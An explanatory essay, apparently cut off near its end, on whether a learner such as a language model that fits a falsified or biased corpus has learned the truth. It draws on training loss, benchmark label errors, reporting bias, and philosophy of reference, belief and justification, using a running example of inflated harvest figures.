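# Learning from false data: whether a learner trained on a biased or falsified corpus has learned the truth

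## What does a learner take from a corpus, and how can the corpus be wrong?

A person or system learns from false data when it forms its picture of the world from records, teaching or text that misstate it. This is common. Most people have never checked most of what they believe about history, medicine or distant countries; they learned it from teachers and books, and the teachers learned it from other books. Philosophers study the problem as part of testimony, which concerns what people can know on the word of others. Statisticians treat it as measurement error or label noise. It is a practical problem for developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, because these models learn nearly everything from a body of text that nobody has verified.

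The learner is the person or system that does the learning, and the corpus is all the records or text it learns from. Data fidelity is how well the learner reproduces or predicts the corpus. Truth is agreement with how the world is, whatever the corpus contains. An inherited error is a falsehood that a learner picks up by learning correctly from its sources.

Suppose a district harvests 100, 80 and 120 tonnes of grain in three successive years. The ministry of agriculture, wishing to look successful, multiplies each figure by 1.5 and publishes 150, 120 and 180. A learner has only these published figures and accurate tables of rainfall and sown area. It learns to predict the published figures exactly from rainfall and area, so its error against them is zero every year. Against the actual harvests, its errors are 50, 40 and 60 tonnes. The learner has perfect data fidelity and is wrong about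 every harvest, even though it made no mistake in learning from the data. A more capable learner with the same tables would have predicted the same numbers.

### What training a language model aims at

We can state this gap exactly for language models. Developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the model to give a high probability to whichever token comes next. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up. The corpus defines a probability distribution over sequences of tokens, and training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. The loss on a token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, and about 6.9, using natural logarithms, if the model gave it one chance in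 a thousand.

Write p for the probabilities in the corpus and q for the model's. The loss is −Σ p(x) log q(x), summed over the possible continuations x. Adding and subtracting Σ p(x) log p(x) splits it in two:

loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the text itself is, and no learner can reduce it. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also derive this minimum by showing that a very small shift of q away from p causes no first-order change in the loss, because the probabilities must still add up to one.

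No term in this formula refers to the world, though notation can hide this. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) write the loss as S(True) + D(True‖Model), where "True" means the distribution of the data. When they conclude that billion-parameter models are nearly perfect models of a set of tiny web images, they mean only that the models match the images in that set.

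Suppose nine in ten of the sentences about the first year's harvest give the ministry's figure of 150 tonnes, and one in ten, from a local newspaper that sent someone to look, gives the true figure of 100. The loss on that figure is lowest, at about 0.33, for a model that gives 150 a probability of 0.9. A model that gave 100 a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 2.08, and further training would move it back towards the ministry's figure.

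The world affects the model indirectly, through p. Much of what people write is accurate, and where it is, a model that fits their text better will usually be right more often. This is why language models can answer questions at all. But the model's accuracy depends on the writers' accuracy, which varies by subject.

Inherited error differs from hallucination, the failure that has had most of the attention, in which a model produces a plausible falsehood that may appear nowhere in its corpus. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a well-trained base model (one that has been through next-token training only) should produce some errors even if its corpus contains none. If a fifth of the birthdays in the corpus appear there exactly once, they expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. These errors come from imperfect fit, so an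 ideal model with q equal to p would avoid them, though it would need an impractical amount of data. If the corpus contained falsehoods, however, the ideal model would repeat them at exactly the rate at which they occur in the text. Kalai and colleagues list this under "garbage in, garbage out" and don't treat it formally, since they think the statistics are self-evident.

This needs two qualifications. First, the review *Hallucination to Truth* (2025) observes that models absorb inaccuracies and fiction in training without any explicit mechanism for telling truth from falsehood. They might still learn implicitly which kinds of text tend to be consistent, because a corpus also contains retractions, quarrels and arithmetic. Experiments on mixed corpora can test how far they do. Second, developers seldom release a base model without training it further on human or automated judgements of its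 answers. Kalai and colleagues note that this second stage reduces some inherited errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It can do so only where the judges know better than the corpus; judges who had read only the ministry's bulletins would mark 150 as correct.

### Why a held-out test does not help

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to train the learner on part of the data and test it on the rest. This detects a learner that has merely memorised its training examples. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, explains what the test guarantees if all the examples are random draws from one distribution P. The accuracy of a rule f is the probability that f(X) = Y for an example (X, Y) drawn from P. If nobody has used the test examples to choose f, the score on them is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy, and with a large test set it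 will probably be close.

Y, however, is whatever label or figure the corpus supplies. If we hold back the third year of the harvest and train the learner on the first two years and on other districts where the ministry applied the same multiplier, it predicts 180 tonnes. This matches the held-out figure, so measured accuracy is 100%, even though the barn held 120 tonnes. More test years from the same ministry would make the accuracy estimate more precise but would not reveal the error.

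In *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), the experimenters produced this effect on purpose by putting the same systematic labelling errors into the training and validation data. The models appeared to perform well with as many as 25% of the labels wrong, but testing them on clean labels showed the damage.

A corpus can also be wrong without anyone intending it. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages that came out of lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Researchers use it to test whether programs can sort documents into 16 types, such as letter, memo and invoice. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven student volunteers inspect every page over about two years, and concluded that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. If the test pages have a similar error rate, the output of a model with 98.8% accuracy must match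 a wrong label on at least 9% of them.

Some of that agreement may come from memorization, since roughly 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. But the errors are also systematic, so a model can learn them. Of the 3,878 "letters" that the team relabeled, 84% were memos, and mistakes of this sort follow the same pattern in the training, validation and test pages. Most copies of a placeholder page with the words "image not available online" carry the label "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels classified all 54 placeholder pages in the test set as advertisements, including the 11 that had some other label.

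An older audit suggests that more capable learners can reproduce such mistakes more often. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across the test sets of ten widely used collections, and had human workers correct many of them. On the mislabelled examples, the larger image classifiers agreed with the wrong labels more often than the smaller ones did, and with the corrected labels less often, which nobody could have known from the original labels alone. The effect was too small to change the overall ranking of models on the benchmarks as they stood, but it would have changed some rankings if errors had been more common. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, a rise of six percentage points in the share of mislabelled examples would have put a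 small network ahead of a larger one from the same family.

Machine-learning researchers call the labels they score against "ground truth". *Position* (2026) objects that the phrase is less neutral than it sounds, because people construct every such standard and could have constructed it differently. Accuracy against the standard may therefore only reproduce current practice. This objection is fair for a category like "letter", whose boundary with "memo" is partly a convention. It applies less well to the harvest, where the standard is false and weighing the crop would show the error.

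### Ways for a corpus to be wrong

How much harm a false corpus does depends less on the number of its falsehoods than on their arrangement.

Random error follows no pattern that a learner could predict. A careless clerk at an honest ministry might publish 103, 78 and 119. If his errors are as often too high as too low, they tend to cancel over many years, and a learner that fits the overall trend will be nearer the truth than most individual entries. Random error is the mildest case and perhaps not the usual one. When Northcutt and colleagues had people check the labels they had flagged as suspect, the errors were mainly systematic.

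A coherent falsehood follows one consistent rule or story, and its parts support one another. The ministry's multiplier is an example, and it would be more coherent if officials also altered the freight and mill records to match, because a learner that cross-checked its sources would then find that they all agreed. Some corruptions of this kind provably cannot be detected from any amount of the same data. Coherent falsehoods can also arise without deliberate deception. The mislabelled memos in RVL-CDIP follow a rule because nobody had written down where one category ended and the next began.

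In a corpus of selective truth, every statement is correct, but the choice or repetition of statements misleads. For example, if harvests were 80, 100 and 120 tonnes and a ministry published only the 100 and 120, its readers would put the average at 110 tonnes instead of 100.

Some false statements in a corpus are honest but outdated beliefs. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, describe Knext, a program that extracted general claims from a large collection of books, news and weblogs. It found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun, and 126 of the claim that the Sun may revolve around the Earth. Some of the 126 may have come from fantasy or from sentences that the program misread, but any that came from old astronomy were false when written, even if the writers believed them. The paper's other example is the many sentences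 that call George Bush president of the United States. Many of those were true when written but are now out of date, and a learner that ignores dates will treat them as evidence about the present.

### Reporting bias

A corpus of true statements can be selective even if nobody censors it. Gordon and Van Durme named the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them "reporting bias". In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, "murdered" occurred 2,843,529 times and "breathed" 725,034 times. "Was late" appeared about fifteen times as often as "was on time". Plane crashes appeared more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes, although a mile on a motorcycle in the United States was about 650 times as likely to end in a crash as a mile in a plane. A learner that treated frequency in text as frequency in life would misjudge everyday risks.

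A corpus can misrepresent the world even when the speakers are honest, because they choose what to mention. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that speakers try to say as much as the occasion requires and no more. So they leave out what the listener already knows, such as the fact that a man has two legs. They also prefer to mention what is interesting.

A larger model seems to reduce this problem for some facts. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that PaLM and GPT-3, the big language models of the time, were much better than smaller ones at naming an object's typical colour, and closer to human judgement, even though people rarely write that a banana is yellow. The evidence from captioned images is less encouraging. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) looked for captions that say where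 things are, how many there are, what is absent, or what came before and after. It estimates that only 0.1% of captions in LAION, a web collection of about two billion captioned images, convey a spatial relation. The models tested did poorly on questions about such details, and neither more data nor more parameters closed the gap. Training on captions by annotators who were told to include the missing details did help.

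The two results are compatible. A model can work out an object's colour from many scattered mentions, because "black" means much the same thing whether it describes shoes or horses. When almost every writer omits the same thing, the model has little to work from, and more text from the same writers repeats the omission. The models in the second study are no longer the newest, so its scores may well be out of date, but its explanation of why people leave these things out does not depend on those scores.

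### Three meanings of "biased"

People call all sorts of corpora biased, and the word covers three complaints that need separating.

One kind of error is statistical bias, which *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) defines as a systematic mismatch between the sample a model learns from and the world as it currently is, caused by unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. The definition applies whether or not anyone is at fault, so it covers both the inflated harvest figures and text that mentions murder more often than breathing.

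Prejudice is a fault in how somebody reached a judgement. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) gives the legal usage, in which bias is judgement based on preconceived notions instead of an impartial look at the facts. An inspector who thinks the farmers of some minority are lazy might record low yields for them without visiting their fields. His records will usually be skewed. If hail has flattened those fields, his low figures may be right by luck, but he is just as prejudiced.

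The remaining sense applies to an accurate record of an unjust state of affairs. Suppose the law has confined the same minority to the driest land, and their farms really do yield 60 tonnes where their neighbours' yield 100. An honest inspector records 60. Writers on fairness call this historical or societal bias, and *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) warns that a highly accurate system can still perpetuate it. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020) points out that critics of algorithms that "reproduce bias" may be objecting to the accurate reproduction of existing social patterns. The standard example is crime. Where the police are racist, arrest records measure crime badly, which is a statistical fault. But *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* argues that even perfect measurements of crime would carry societal bias, partly because a society decides what counts as a crime.

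Comparing the records with the world will not reveal bias in this last sense, because the two agree. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines historical bias as a case where a relevant variable depends on a sensitive characteristic of people but in principle should not. That "should not" is a moral judgement, which the learner cannot get from the harvest tables. A learner that predicts 60 tonnes for the minority's farms has learned something true about their yields, but it would be mistaken to infer that these farmers are less able than their neighbours. Better measurement of the grain would not settle whether a bank ought to base its lending on the learner's predictions, because that is a question about justice.

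## What is a learner right about when it fits false data perfectly?

If asked how much grain the district harvested in the first year, the learner that fitted the ministry's figures will answer "150 tonnes", although the barn held 100. Philosophers have given reasons to doubt the obvious description, that the learner has a false belief about the harvest. It might have learned only what the ministry published, in which case it is right. Its words might have taken their meaning from the published figures, so that its answer is true of something other than the grain. Or it might believe nothing and only be disposed to produce certain words. It matters which description is correct, because if the learner has no view about the grain, there is no false belief to correct.

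### Truths about the records

A learner that fits the false data perfectly is still right about some things. It can correctly report that the ministry published 150, 120 and 180. It is also right about the order and proportions of the actual harvests, because the ministry multiplied every figure by the same number. The second year's harvest was the worst, and the third year's was 50% larger than the second's. If the ministry had published 150 every year, the figures would not have preserved even this information.

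But most people who read such figures take them as facts about the harvest, not about the ministry. Suppose one person eats a quarter of a tonne of grain a year. A villager who trusts the bulletins will conclude that the first harvest can feed 600 people, when it can feed only 400. If he looks in the barn, he will change his mind. A historian of propaganda who believed only that the ministry had published a figure of 150 tonnes would have no false belief about grain to correct.

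A language model that has only learned to predict text is more like the historian, at least in its output probabilities. The 0.9 that the best-fitting model gave to the ministry's figure matches the share of sentences about that year that put the harvest at 150 tonnes. It isn't 90% confidence that the harvest was that size. Suppose the ministry reprints its bulletin until 99 in 100 of those sentences give 150. The best-fitting model now gives 150 a probability of 0.99, although a reprint is no new evidence about the crop. The model might also have internal states that track the actual harvest, but we can't tell that from this probability.

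### Davidson's argument that most beliefs are true

The suggestion that a learner's words might get their meaning from its corpus draws on a family of arguments that nobody could be wrong about nearly everything. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave one of the best known in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). His argument begins with an imagined interpreter who meets a speaker of a wholly unknown language.

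1. At first the interpreter can observe only which sentences the speaker accepts as true, and what is happening when she accepts them. Her acceptance depends on what the sentence means and on what she believes, and he knows neither.
2. To get started, he has to assume that she is mostly right. If she accepts a sentence whenever it rains and rejects it otherwise, he takes it to mean that it is raining. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. Without it he could not tell a disagreement from a mistranslation.
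3. Anyone he succeeds in understanding will therefore turn out to have mostly true beliefs, as he sees it.
4. The two of them might share their errors. But an interpreter who knew everything would use the same method and would also find her mostly right, and his standards would be the correct ones.
5. There is nothing more to what a speaker means and believes than a fully informed interpreter could learn. So most of her beliefs are true.

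"Most" is loose here, and Davidson admits that there is no useful way to count beliefs. His more careful claim is that a belief can be presumed true if it fits with a large body of the person's other beliefs.

Critics have concentrated on the step from what an interpreter must think to what is true. Sosa (2003), in *Davidson's Epistemology*, reports Barry Stroud's distinction between a weaker conclusion, that no interpreter could correctly understand a speaker and find her massively wrong, and a stronger one, that no speaker could be massively wrong. Stroud held that the method of interpretation supports only the weaker conclusion, because it does not guarantee that the causes an interpreter assigns to a speaker's sentences are the actual ones. Sosa agrees that the stronger conclusion doesn't follow from the method alone, though he thinks it may still be true. Davidson later dropped his appeal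 to an all-knowing interpreter, writing that it "does not advance my case", but he kept the conclusion and based it on the role causes play in giving beliefs their content. Bueno, in *Davidson and Skepticism*, argues that the theory does not answer the sceptic at all.

Even if the argument succeeds, it does not make the villager right about the harvest. Davidson allows that any particular belief may be false. His method applies directly only to sentences like "it is raining", which people accept or reject as their surroundings change. Other sentences get their meaning through their links with these. The villager learned "grain" and "barn" by handling grain and walking past barns. An interpreter who credits him with many true beliefs about grain and barns can easily interpret him as wrong about the tonnage.

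A learner trained only on text is a harder case, because it has never learned a sentence in this direct way. Davidson holds that in the simplest cases a belief is about its cause, specifically the cause that speaker and interpreter both respond to. A text-only learner and the other readers of a bulletin both respond to the bulletin. One could conclude that the learner's answer is about the bulletin and is therefore true. Davidson's argument would then become the claim that the learner knows only the records, and it would not support the idea that the learner has a mostly true picture of the district.

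### Brains in vats and simulated worlds

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam considered a learner whose whole experience is artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Brains in a Vat* describes a version in which the universe has always contained only brains, a vat, and a laboratory whose computers stimulate the brains, and nobody arranged it. Such a brain seems to be wrong about nearly everything.

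Putnam replied that a word refers to a thing only if the speaker has a suitable causal connection with it. The brain has never had any contact with a vat, even through other speakers who had seen one. Its word "vat" therefore doesn't refer to vats; if it refers to anything, it refers to whatever in the computer produces the brain's apparent experiences of vats. So the brain's thought "I am a brain in a vat" is not a true thought about its situation. Putnam concluded that since we can refer to vats, we are not brains of this sort. Many critics objected that such a causal theory would leave us unable to know what our own words mean. Ludwig (1992) rejects this objection in *Brains in a Vat, Subjectivity, and the Causal Theory of Reference*. Putnam's argument is relevant to the harvest because it also implies that the brain's everyday thoughts may be true, since they are about states of the computer.

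Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He finds Putnam's appeal to causes inconclusive because it doesn't settle which causal connections are enough. Chemists who used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought escaped from burning things had plenty of causal contact with fire, but the word referred to nothing. Chalmers asks what we should think if we discovered that we had always lived in a computer simulation of a whole world. He argues that this amounts to discovering three things: that computation underlies physics, that someone outside our space and time created the physical world, and that our minds are also outside the physical world but interact with it. People have seriously considered each of these ideas, and none would give us a reason to stop believing in tables. On this view, someone who has always lived in a simulation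 is mostly right about tables, even though the tables are made of bits. In a later reply to critics of his book *Reality+*, Chalmers maintains that the objects around us would be real if we were in a simulation.

Chalmers's argument does not apply to the ministry's figures. The simulation he has in mind contains an element for every particle, and these elements interact as particles do. If someone inside it thinks that a barn is full, there is a simulated barn for the thought to be about. In the ministry's case, the only barn is a real one holding 100 tonnes, and an official multiplied that amount to report 150.

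Two other cases in the same essay are closer to learning from falsified data. The hero of *The Truman Show* has lived since birth on a film set among actors. Chalmers thinks Truman is right about the chairs in front of him but wrong about many things further away, which makes his position worse than that of someone in a lifelong simulation. Like Truman, the villager is right about what is near him, his own field, and wrong about the district. Chalmers also considers a man who was connected to a simulation only yesterday and now thinks he is in Las Vegas. His belief is false because he formed his idea of Las Vegas in the ordinary world, and it still refers to the city there. The words in a falsified corpus also still refer to real things, because people used them that way before anyone falsified the figures.

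### Who decides what the words refer to

Externalists about meaning hold that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. Putnam and Davidson were externalists, as was Saul Kripke, who argued that a name refers to whatever its history of use leads back to. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever apply such theories to computers in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). They point out that nobody could find out what a speaker's word "Paris" refers to by examining the speaker alone.

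Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give the example of a student called Luke, who has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats this, he says something false about Peano, because he picked up the name from people whose use of it goes back to Peano. If Luke's beliefs decided what the name referred to, it would refer to Gödel, since everything substantive he believes about "Peano" fits Gödel, and his belief would be true. By contrast, if ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, the marks would not refer to anyone.

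The same reasoning applies to a falsified corpus. Suppose every text a learner has read places Paris on the Danube and calls it the capital of Austria. These descriptions fit Vienna, but the learner's sentences are still false statements about Paris, because the learner took the name from writers who took it from people who used it for Paris. In the harvest bulletins, "tonne" likewise has its usual meaning. The ministry relies on this, since the figure of 150 tonnes would impress nobody if "tonne" were a unit that officials had invented.

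In a note to the 1983 essay, Davidson contrasts his theory with theories like Kripke's and Putnam's. He remarks that theirs tie names to objects the speaker may know nothing about, and so increase the chance of systematic error. His own theory reduces that chance by identifying what a belief is about with what causes it. Kripke's account is more convincing for a learner that gets its facts second-hand, because it explains how Luke can be wrong about someone he has never met. Anyone who learns from records is usually in Luke's position.

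Whether it covers language models is less certain. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model doesn't need to have seen or touched anything for its words to refer, because its training text already has a history that connects it with the world. They do not claim to have proved that the words do refer. It remains open whether the model belongs to the community of people who use the words. Membership might require an intention to use a word as others do, if only the implicit kind that a young child has. They leave undecided whether models have such intentions, and warn against asking more of a model than of a child. They also describe Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen as his only contact with other people, and who learns to use it competently. They expect most people would accept that his word "Peano" refers to Peano.

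*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) replies that their view does not follow directly from externalism. A speaker can intend to refer to a thing without knowing anything about its nature or how the reference comes about. The examples of ignorant speakers therefore show that reference does not require knowledge, but it may still require intention. This objection is fair, and Izzy's case does not answer it, since he presumably has intentions. If the objection succeeds, a model's answer of "150 tonnes" is neither true nor false in itself, though a reader who takes it as a statement will still form a false belief.

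### How much falsehood would change the meaning?

An interpreter who wants to find the learner right has one good option, which is to take "tonne" to mean two-thirds of a tonne. Then 150, 120 and 180 "tonnes" are 100, 80 and 120 real tonnes, and every published figure is true. Number words are hard to reinterpret; Chalmers counts "two" among the words whose meaning doesn't vary with the speaker's surroundings. Davidson compares interpretation with measurement, where multiplying all the weights by a positive constant gives an equally good scale.

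Reinterpreting "tonne" doesn't remove the villager's mistake, because he also uses the word in his correct belief that a person eats a quarter of a tonne a year. If "tonne" means two-thirds of a tonne throughout, this belief becomes false. If it has the special meaning only in harvest figures, his beliefs about the harvest and the ration are both true, but he makes an arithmetic mistake when he divides 150 small tonnes by a quarter of a full tonne, and he still expects to feed 600 people instead of 400.

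Now suppose officials multiply every weight in the country by 1.5, including rations, lorry loads and the numbers on the scales. The ration becomes 0.375 "tonnes", and dividing 150 by 0.375 gives the correct answer, 400. Nobody who relies on these figures will misjudge the food supply. Here charity does favour giving "tonne" a new meaning, and the ministry has changed the unit without deceiving anyone. This agrees with Davidson's remark that a speaker who wants people to understand him cannot systematically deceive them about which sentences he holds true. The officials can mislead people about the harvest only if people use "tonne" honestly in most other places.

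Whether false sentences are errors or have taken on a new meaning depends on whether they fit something else, and whether people's dealings with the world go well when we read them that way. No percentage of false sentences marks the change. If a corpus ascribed to Paris everything that is true of Vienna, "Paris" could be read as a name for Vienna. If it described a city unlike any that exists, a charitable interpreter would have no other city to assign to the name. On a Kripkean view, even the good fit with Vienna is not enough at first, though reference can shift over time. Gareth Evans's example is "Madagascar", which once named part of the African mainland and came to name the island after Europeans misunderstood it. That shift required people who used the name in dealing with the island, whereas readers who only repeat what a book tells them about Paris have no such dealings with Vienna.

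### Does the learner believe anything?

A sentence can be false even if nobody believes it, as in a book nobody has read. So even if "150 tonnes" is false, the learner may not have a false belief.

Davidson sets a high standard for belief in *The Emergence of Thought*. A belief's content depends on its place among many others, so no one can have just one. A believer must also have desires and intentions, and must understand that its beliefs may be mistaken. Davidson thinks we get this idea of error from other people, when they react to something we both face in a way we didn't expect. He writes that we could train a mouse with suitable vocal cords to say "cheese", but the word would mean nothing when the mouse uttered it. A formula that calculates published tonnage from rainfall and sown area meets none of these conditions. It has no beliefs, true or false, and the error belongs to whoever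 takes its output for the size of the crop.

Language models fall somewhere between the formula and the villager. They connect sentences with one another in great detail, which meets part of Davidson's demand, but they do not obviously share an environment with anyone as he requires. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann's *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) rejects the quick argument that a system trained only to predict text cannot have beliefs. Natural selection favoured animals for reproducing, not for being right, but keeping track of the truth helped them reproduce, and it might similarly help a model predict text. Their later paper, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet, at least to some degree, before we count it as something like a belief. The state should be accurate, cohere with the model's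 other states of the same kind, work the same way across different subjects, and be used by the model in producing its answers.

The harvest example shows how these conditions could hold for a falsehood. Suppose a model has an internal state that falsely represents the first harvest as 150 tonnes. The state is consistent with how the model represents the other years, it is of the same kind as the model's states about coal and shipping, and the model uses it when someone asks how many people the district could feed. If every state had to be accurate, there could be no false beliefs, so the accuracy condition has to apply to the model's states as a whole. It then resembles Davidson's claim that error makes sense only against a background of truth. A model trained on mostly accurate text about the world and a false chapter on one district could meet this condition. It would be much harder to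 meet for a model whose entire corpus was false, and the view that such a model merely reproduces text would be more plausible.

### Can a correct prediction of a falsehood be an error?

Any account of belief has to explain how a state can be about something and still misrepresent it. If a state represented whatever caused it, it could never be false. Teleosemantics, a theory that Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed in the 1980s, explains misrepresentation in terms of function. A heart that fails to pump is still a heart, because natural selection preserved hearts for pumping. Similarly, a state misrepresents when its function is to correspond to some condition and that condition does not hold.

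Dretske's example is a bacterium with tiny internal magnets. In northern waters they pull it towards magnetic north, which also takes it downwards, away from the surface oxygen that would kill it. If someone holds a bar magnet above it, it swims up and dies. If the magnets' job is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly and the bacterium was unlucky. Millikan would look instead at what the rest of the organism needs from them, which is guidance to water without oxygen. On that description, they misrepresented where the safe water was.

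A model trained only to predict the next token raises the same difficulty, because training kept whatever states lowered the loss on the text. When such a model completes the ministry's bulletin with "150", it does exactly what training selected it to do. Judged only as a prediction of the text, the answer is not an error, just as a stenographer makes no error in taking down a minister's lie. The resulting sentence may still be false. If someone uses the model to plan food supplies, the answer is wrong for that purpose, because planning depends on how much grain there actually is.

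Further training can change the function of the model's states. If developers reward true answers, checking them against weighed crops, then states that produce "150" fail to perform the function that training now selects for. The function is less clear if the judges know only the ministry's bulletins, because they mean to reward truth but actually reward agreement with the bulletins. The training history fits both descriptions of the function, and teleosemantics has no agreed way to choose between them.

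## Can someone taught falsehoods be justified, and can false teaching yield knowledge?

The villager who trusts the ministry's bulletins has beliefs, whether or not formulas and language models do. He believes, for example, that the first harvest came to 150 tonnes. This is false, so he can't know it, but he may still be justified in believing it. Philosophers call a belief justified if the believer holds it properly, rather than on a whim or against the evidence. The villager read an official publication, had no reason to suspect it, and drew the conclusion any sensible reader would have drawn.

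Internalists about justification think this is enough. On their view, justification depends only on how things stand from the believer's own perspective, so two people who are exactly alike inside are equally justified. Externalists hold that it also depends on how the belief is connected to the world, and the villager's connection to the harvest is a bad one. (Externalism about meaning, which Putnam and Davidson held, is a separate doctrine, and a philosopher can accept either without the other.)

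### The new evil demon

Descartes imagined a demon that deceived him about everything, and asked what he could still know. Stewart Cohen used the demon to ask about justification. The argument first appeared in Lehrer and Cohen's *Justification, truth, and coherence* (1983), which credits Cohen with the criticisms of rival theories, and he developed it alone in *Justification and truth* (1984). His target was reliabilism, an externalist theory that Alvin Goldman had put forward a few years earlier. Reliabilists count a belief as justified if it was produced by a process that tends to produce true beliefs, such as eyesight in good light, rather than one that doesn't, such as wishful thinking.

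Imagine a woman looking at her hands, and a counterpart who has no hands but whose experiences and memories, produced by a deceiving demon, match hers exactly. The counterpart reasons just as carefully, but in her world eyesight almost never leads to a true belief, so the reliabilist seems forced to call her unjustified and the first woman justified. Cohen thought this clearly false, because a person whose belief fits her evidence can't be responsible for circumstances she can't detect.

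The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* lists six reliabilist responses. The bluntest is to deny that the demon's victim is justified. Another is to measure reliability outside the demon's world, for instance in "normal worlds" that fit our general beliefs about the actual world. Goldman later distinguished strong justification, which requires a reliable process, from weak justification, which a blameless believer can have without a reliable process. *Reliability and Two Kinds of Epistemic Justification* similarly separates an objective notion of justification from a subjective one, and concludes that Cohen's example can't refute externalists because externalists were never discussing the subjective notion.

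The villager is a harder case for reliabilists than the demon's victim, because only a small part of what he reads is false. Suppose that 97 of every 100 printed statements he has read are true and the other three are the ministry's harvest figures. The process behind his belief is 97% reliable if it is described as "believing what is in print", but it has produced only false beliefs if it is described as "believing the ministry's harvest figures", and both descriptions fit what he did. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing between such descriptions the generality problem. Until reliabilists solve it, they have no settled verdict on someone who learns from a mostly accurate corpus with a falsified section.

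### Begby on rational prejudice

Endre Begby's book *Prejudice* (2021) discusses people misled by schools and families rather than by demons. He defines a prejudice as a negative stereotype about a group of people, and argues that someone can be justified in holding one even though it is false. On his evidentialist standard, a belief is justified to the extent that the evidence the person has, or should have, supports it.

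Begby gives the example of Johnny, a schoolboy whose teachers and other adults tell him that boys are better at mathematics than girls. The best students in his mathematics class are boys. Begby thinks Johnny may be justified in believing what he is told, because he has responded properly to the evidence he has, though the belief is unfortunate and we may wish he had better evidence. In *Prejudiced Belief* (2021), a short essay for a Cardiff University blog, Begby stresses that families and school curricula spread prejudice, and that what they teach can be very strong evidence. He asks what else a child in such surroundings should believe.

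Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of evidence combine. Johnny starts out undecided about whether boys are better, at 50%. If boys and girls are equally good, each of the top three places goes to a boy with probability 0.5, and all three do with probability 0.125. If boys are somewhat better, so that each place goes to a boy with probability 0.6, all three do with probability 0.216. Seeing three boys at the top therefore multiplies the odds that boys are better by 0.216/0.125, or about 1.7, which brings Johnny to 63%. Then his teacher tells him that boys are better. If he reasonably thinks a teacher is nine times as likely to say this if it is true as if it is false, the odds go up ninefold and he reaches 94%.

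So most of Johnny's evidence comes from the teacher's word. It is doubtful whether he has to treat the classroom as evidence at all. The top three might also share a bus route, and he would be foolish to draw conclusions about bus routes from that. He needs some reason to think that sex is the grouping that matters, and in practice he gets it from the adults. The factor of nine may also be far too high, because the teacher may only be repeating what he was taught, but Johnny can't easily find that out.

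Begby adds that a justified prejudice can survive contrary evidence. One girl can excel at mathematics even if boys are better on average. Adults may also warn Johnny that certain people will tell him otherwise and that he shouldn't listen to them. Begby calls this evidential preemption, and argues that if Johnny is justified in accepting what the adults say about girls, he is usually justified in accepting the warning too.

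If Johnny grows up and denies a girl a place she deserved, he has still wronged her, and Begby argues that he may owe her compensation even if he is not to blame. Begby sees this as an advantage for victims of prejudice, who can seek redress without first proving that whoever discriminated against them should have known better.

In a review of *Prejudice*, McKenna accepts much of this, including that a belief that fits the evidence deserves some kind of credit, but he worries that Begby leaves out another kind of assessment. If a whole society has forgotten a genocide in its past, its members may have false beliefs about their history that fit all their evidence. McKenna thinks something is still wrong with those beliefs, and with people whose situation makes them mostly wrong about a subject.

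Madva (2022), in *Shadowboxing with Social Justice Warriors*, is much harsher. He complains that Begby relies on imaginary, intellectually blameless characters with no access to contrary evidence, and that in the extreme these cases become evil demon scenarios. Madva thinks Begby shows only that rational prejudice is possible, and that hardly anyone denies this. He also points out that psychologists have studied something very like evidential preemption for sixty years, under the name of inoculation, and that Begby cites none of their work.

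Madva's complaint is serious if we want to know how many actual bigots are justified. But Johnny's case only has to be possible for Begby to show that good reasoning from the available evidence doesn't guarantee a true belief, or even an unprejudiced one. Whether any real person is in Johnny's position depends on how much contrary evidence he has encountered and how he responded to it.

### Srinivasan's reversal

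Amia Srinivasan does not think that fitting the evidence is enough to justify a belief. *Radical Externalism* (Srinivasan 2020) describes Radha, a woman in rural India whose husband regularly beats her and tells her it is her own fault for not being obedient or caring enough. Her parents, elders and friends agree, and nobody she knows has ever said anything different. Radha has thought about it thoroughly and believes she deserves the beatings.

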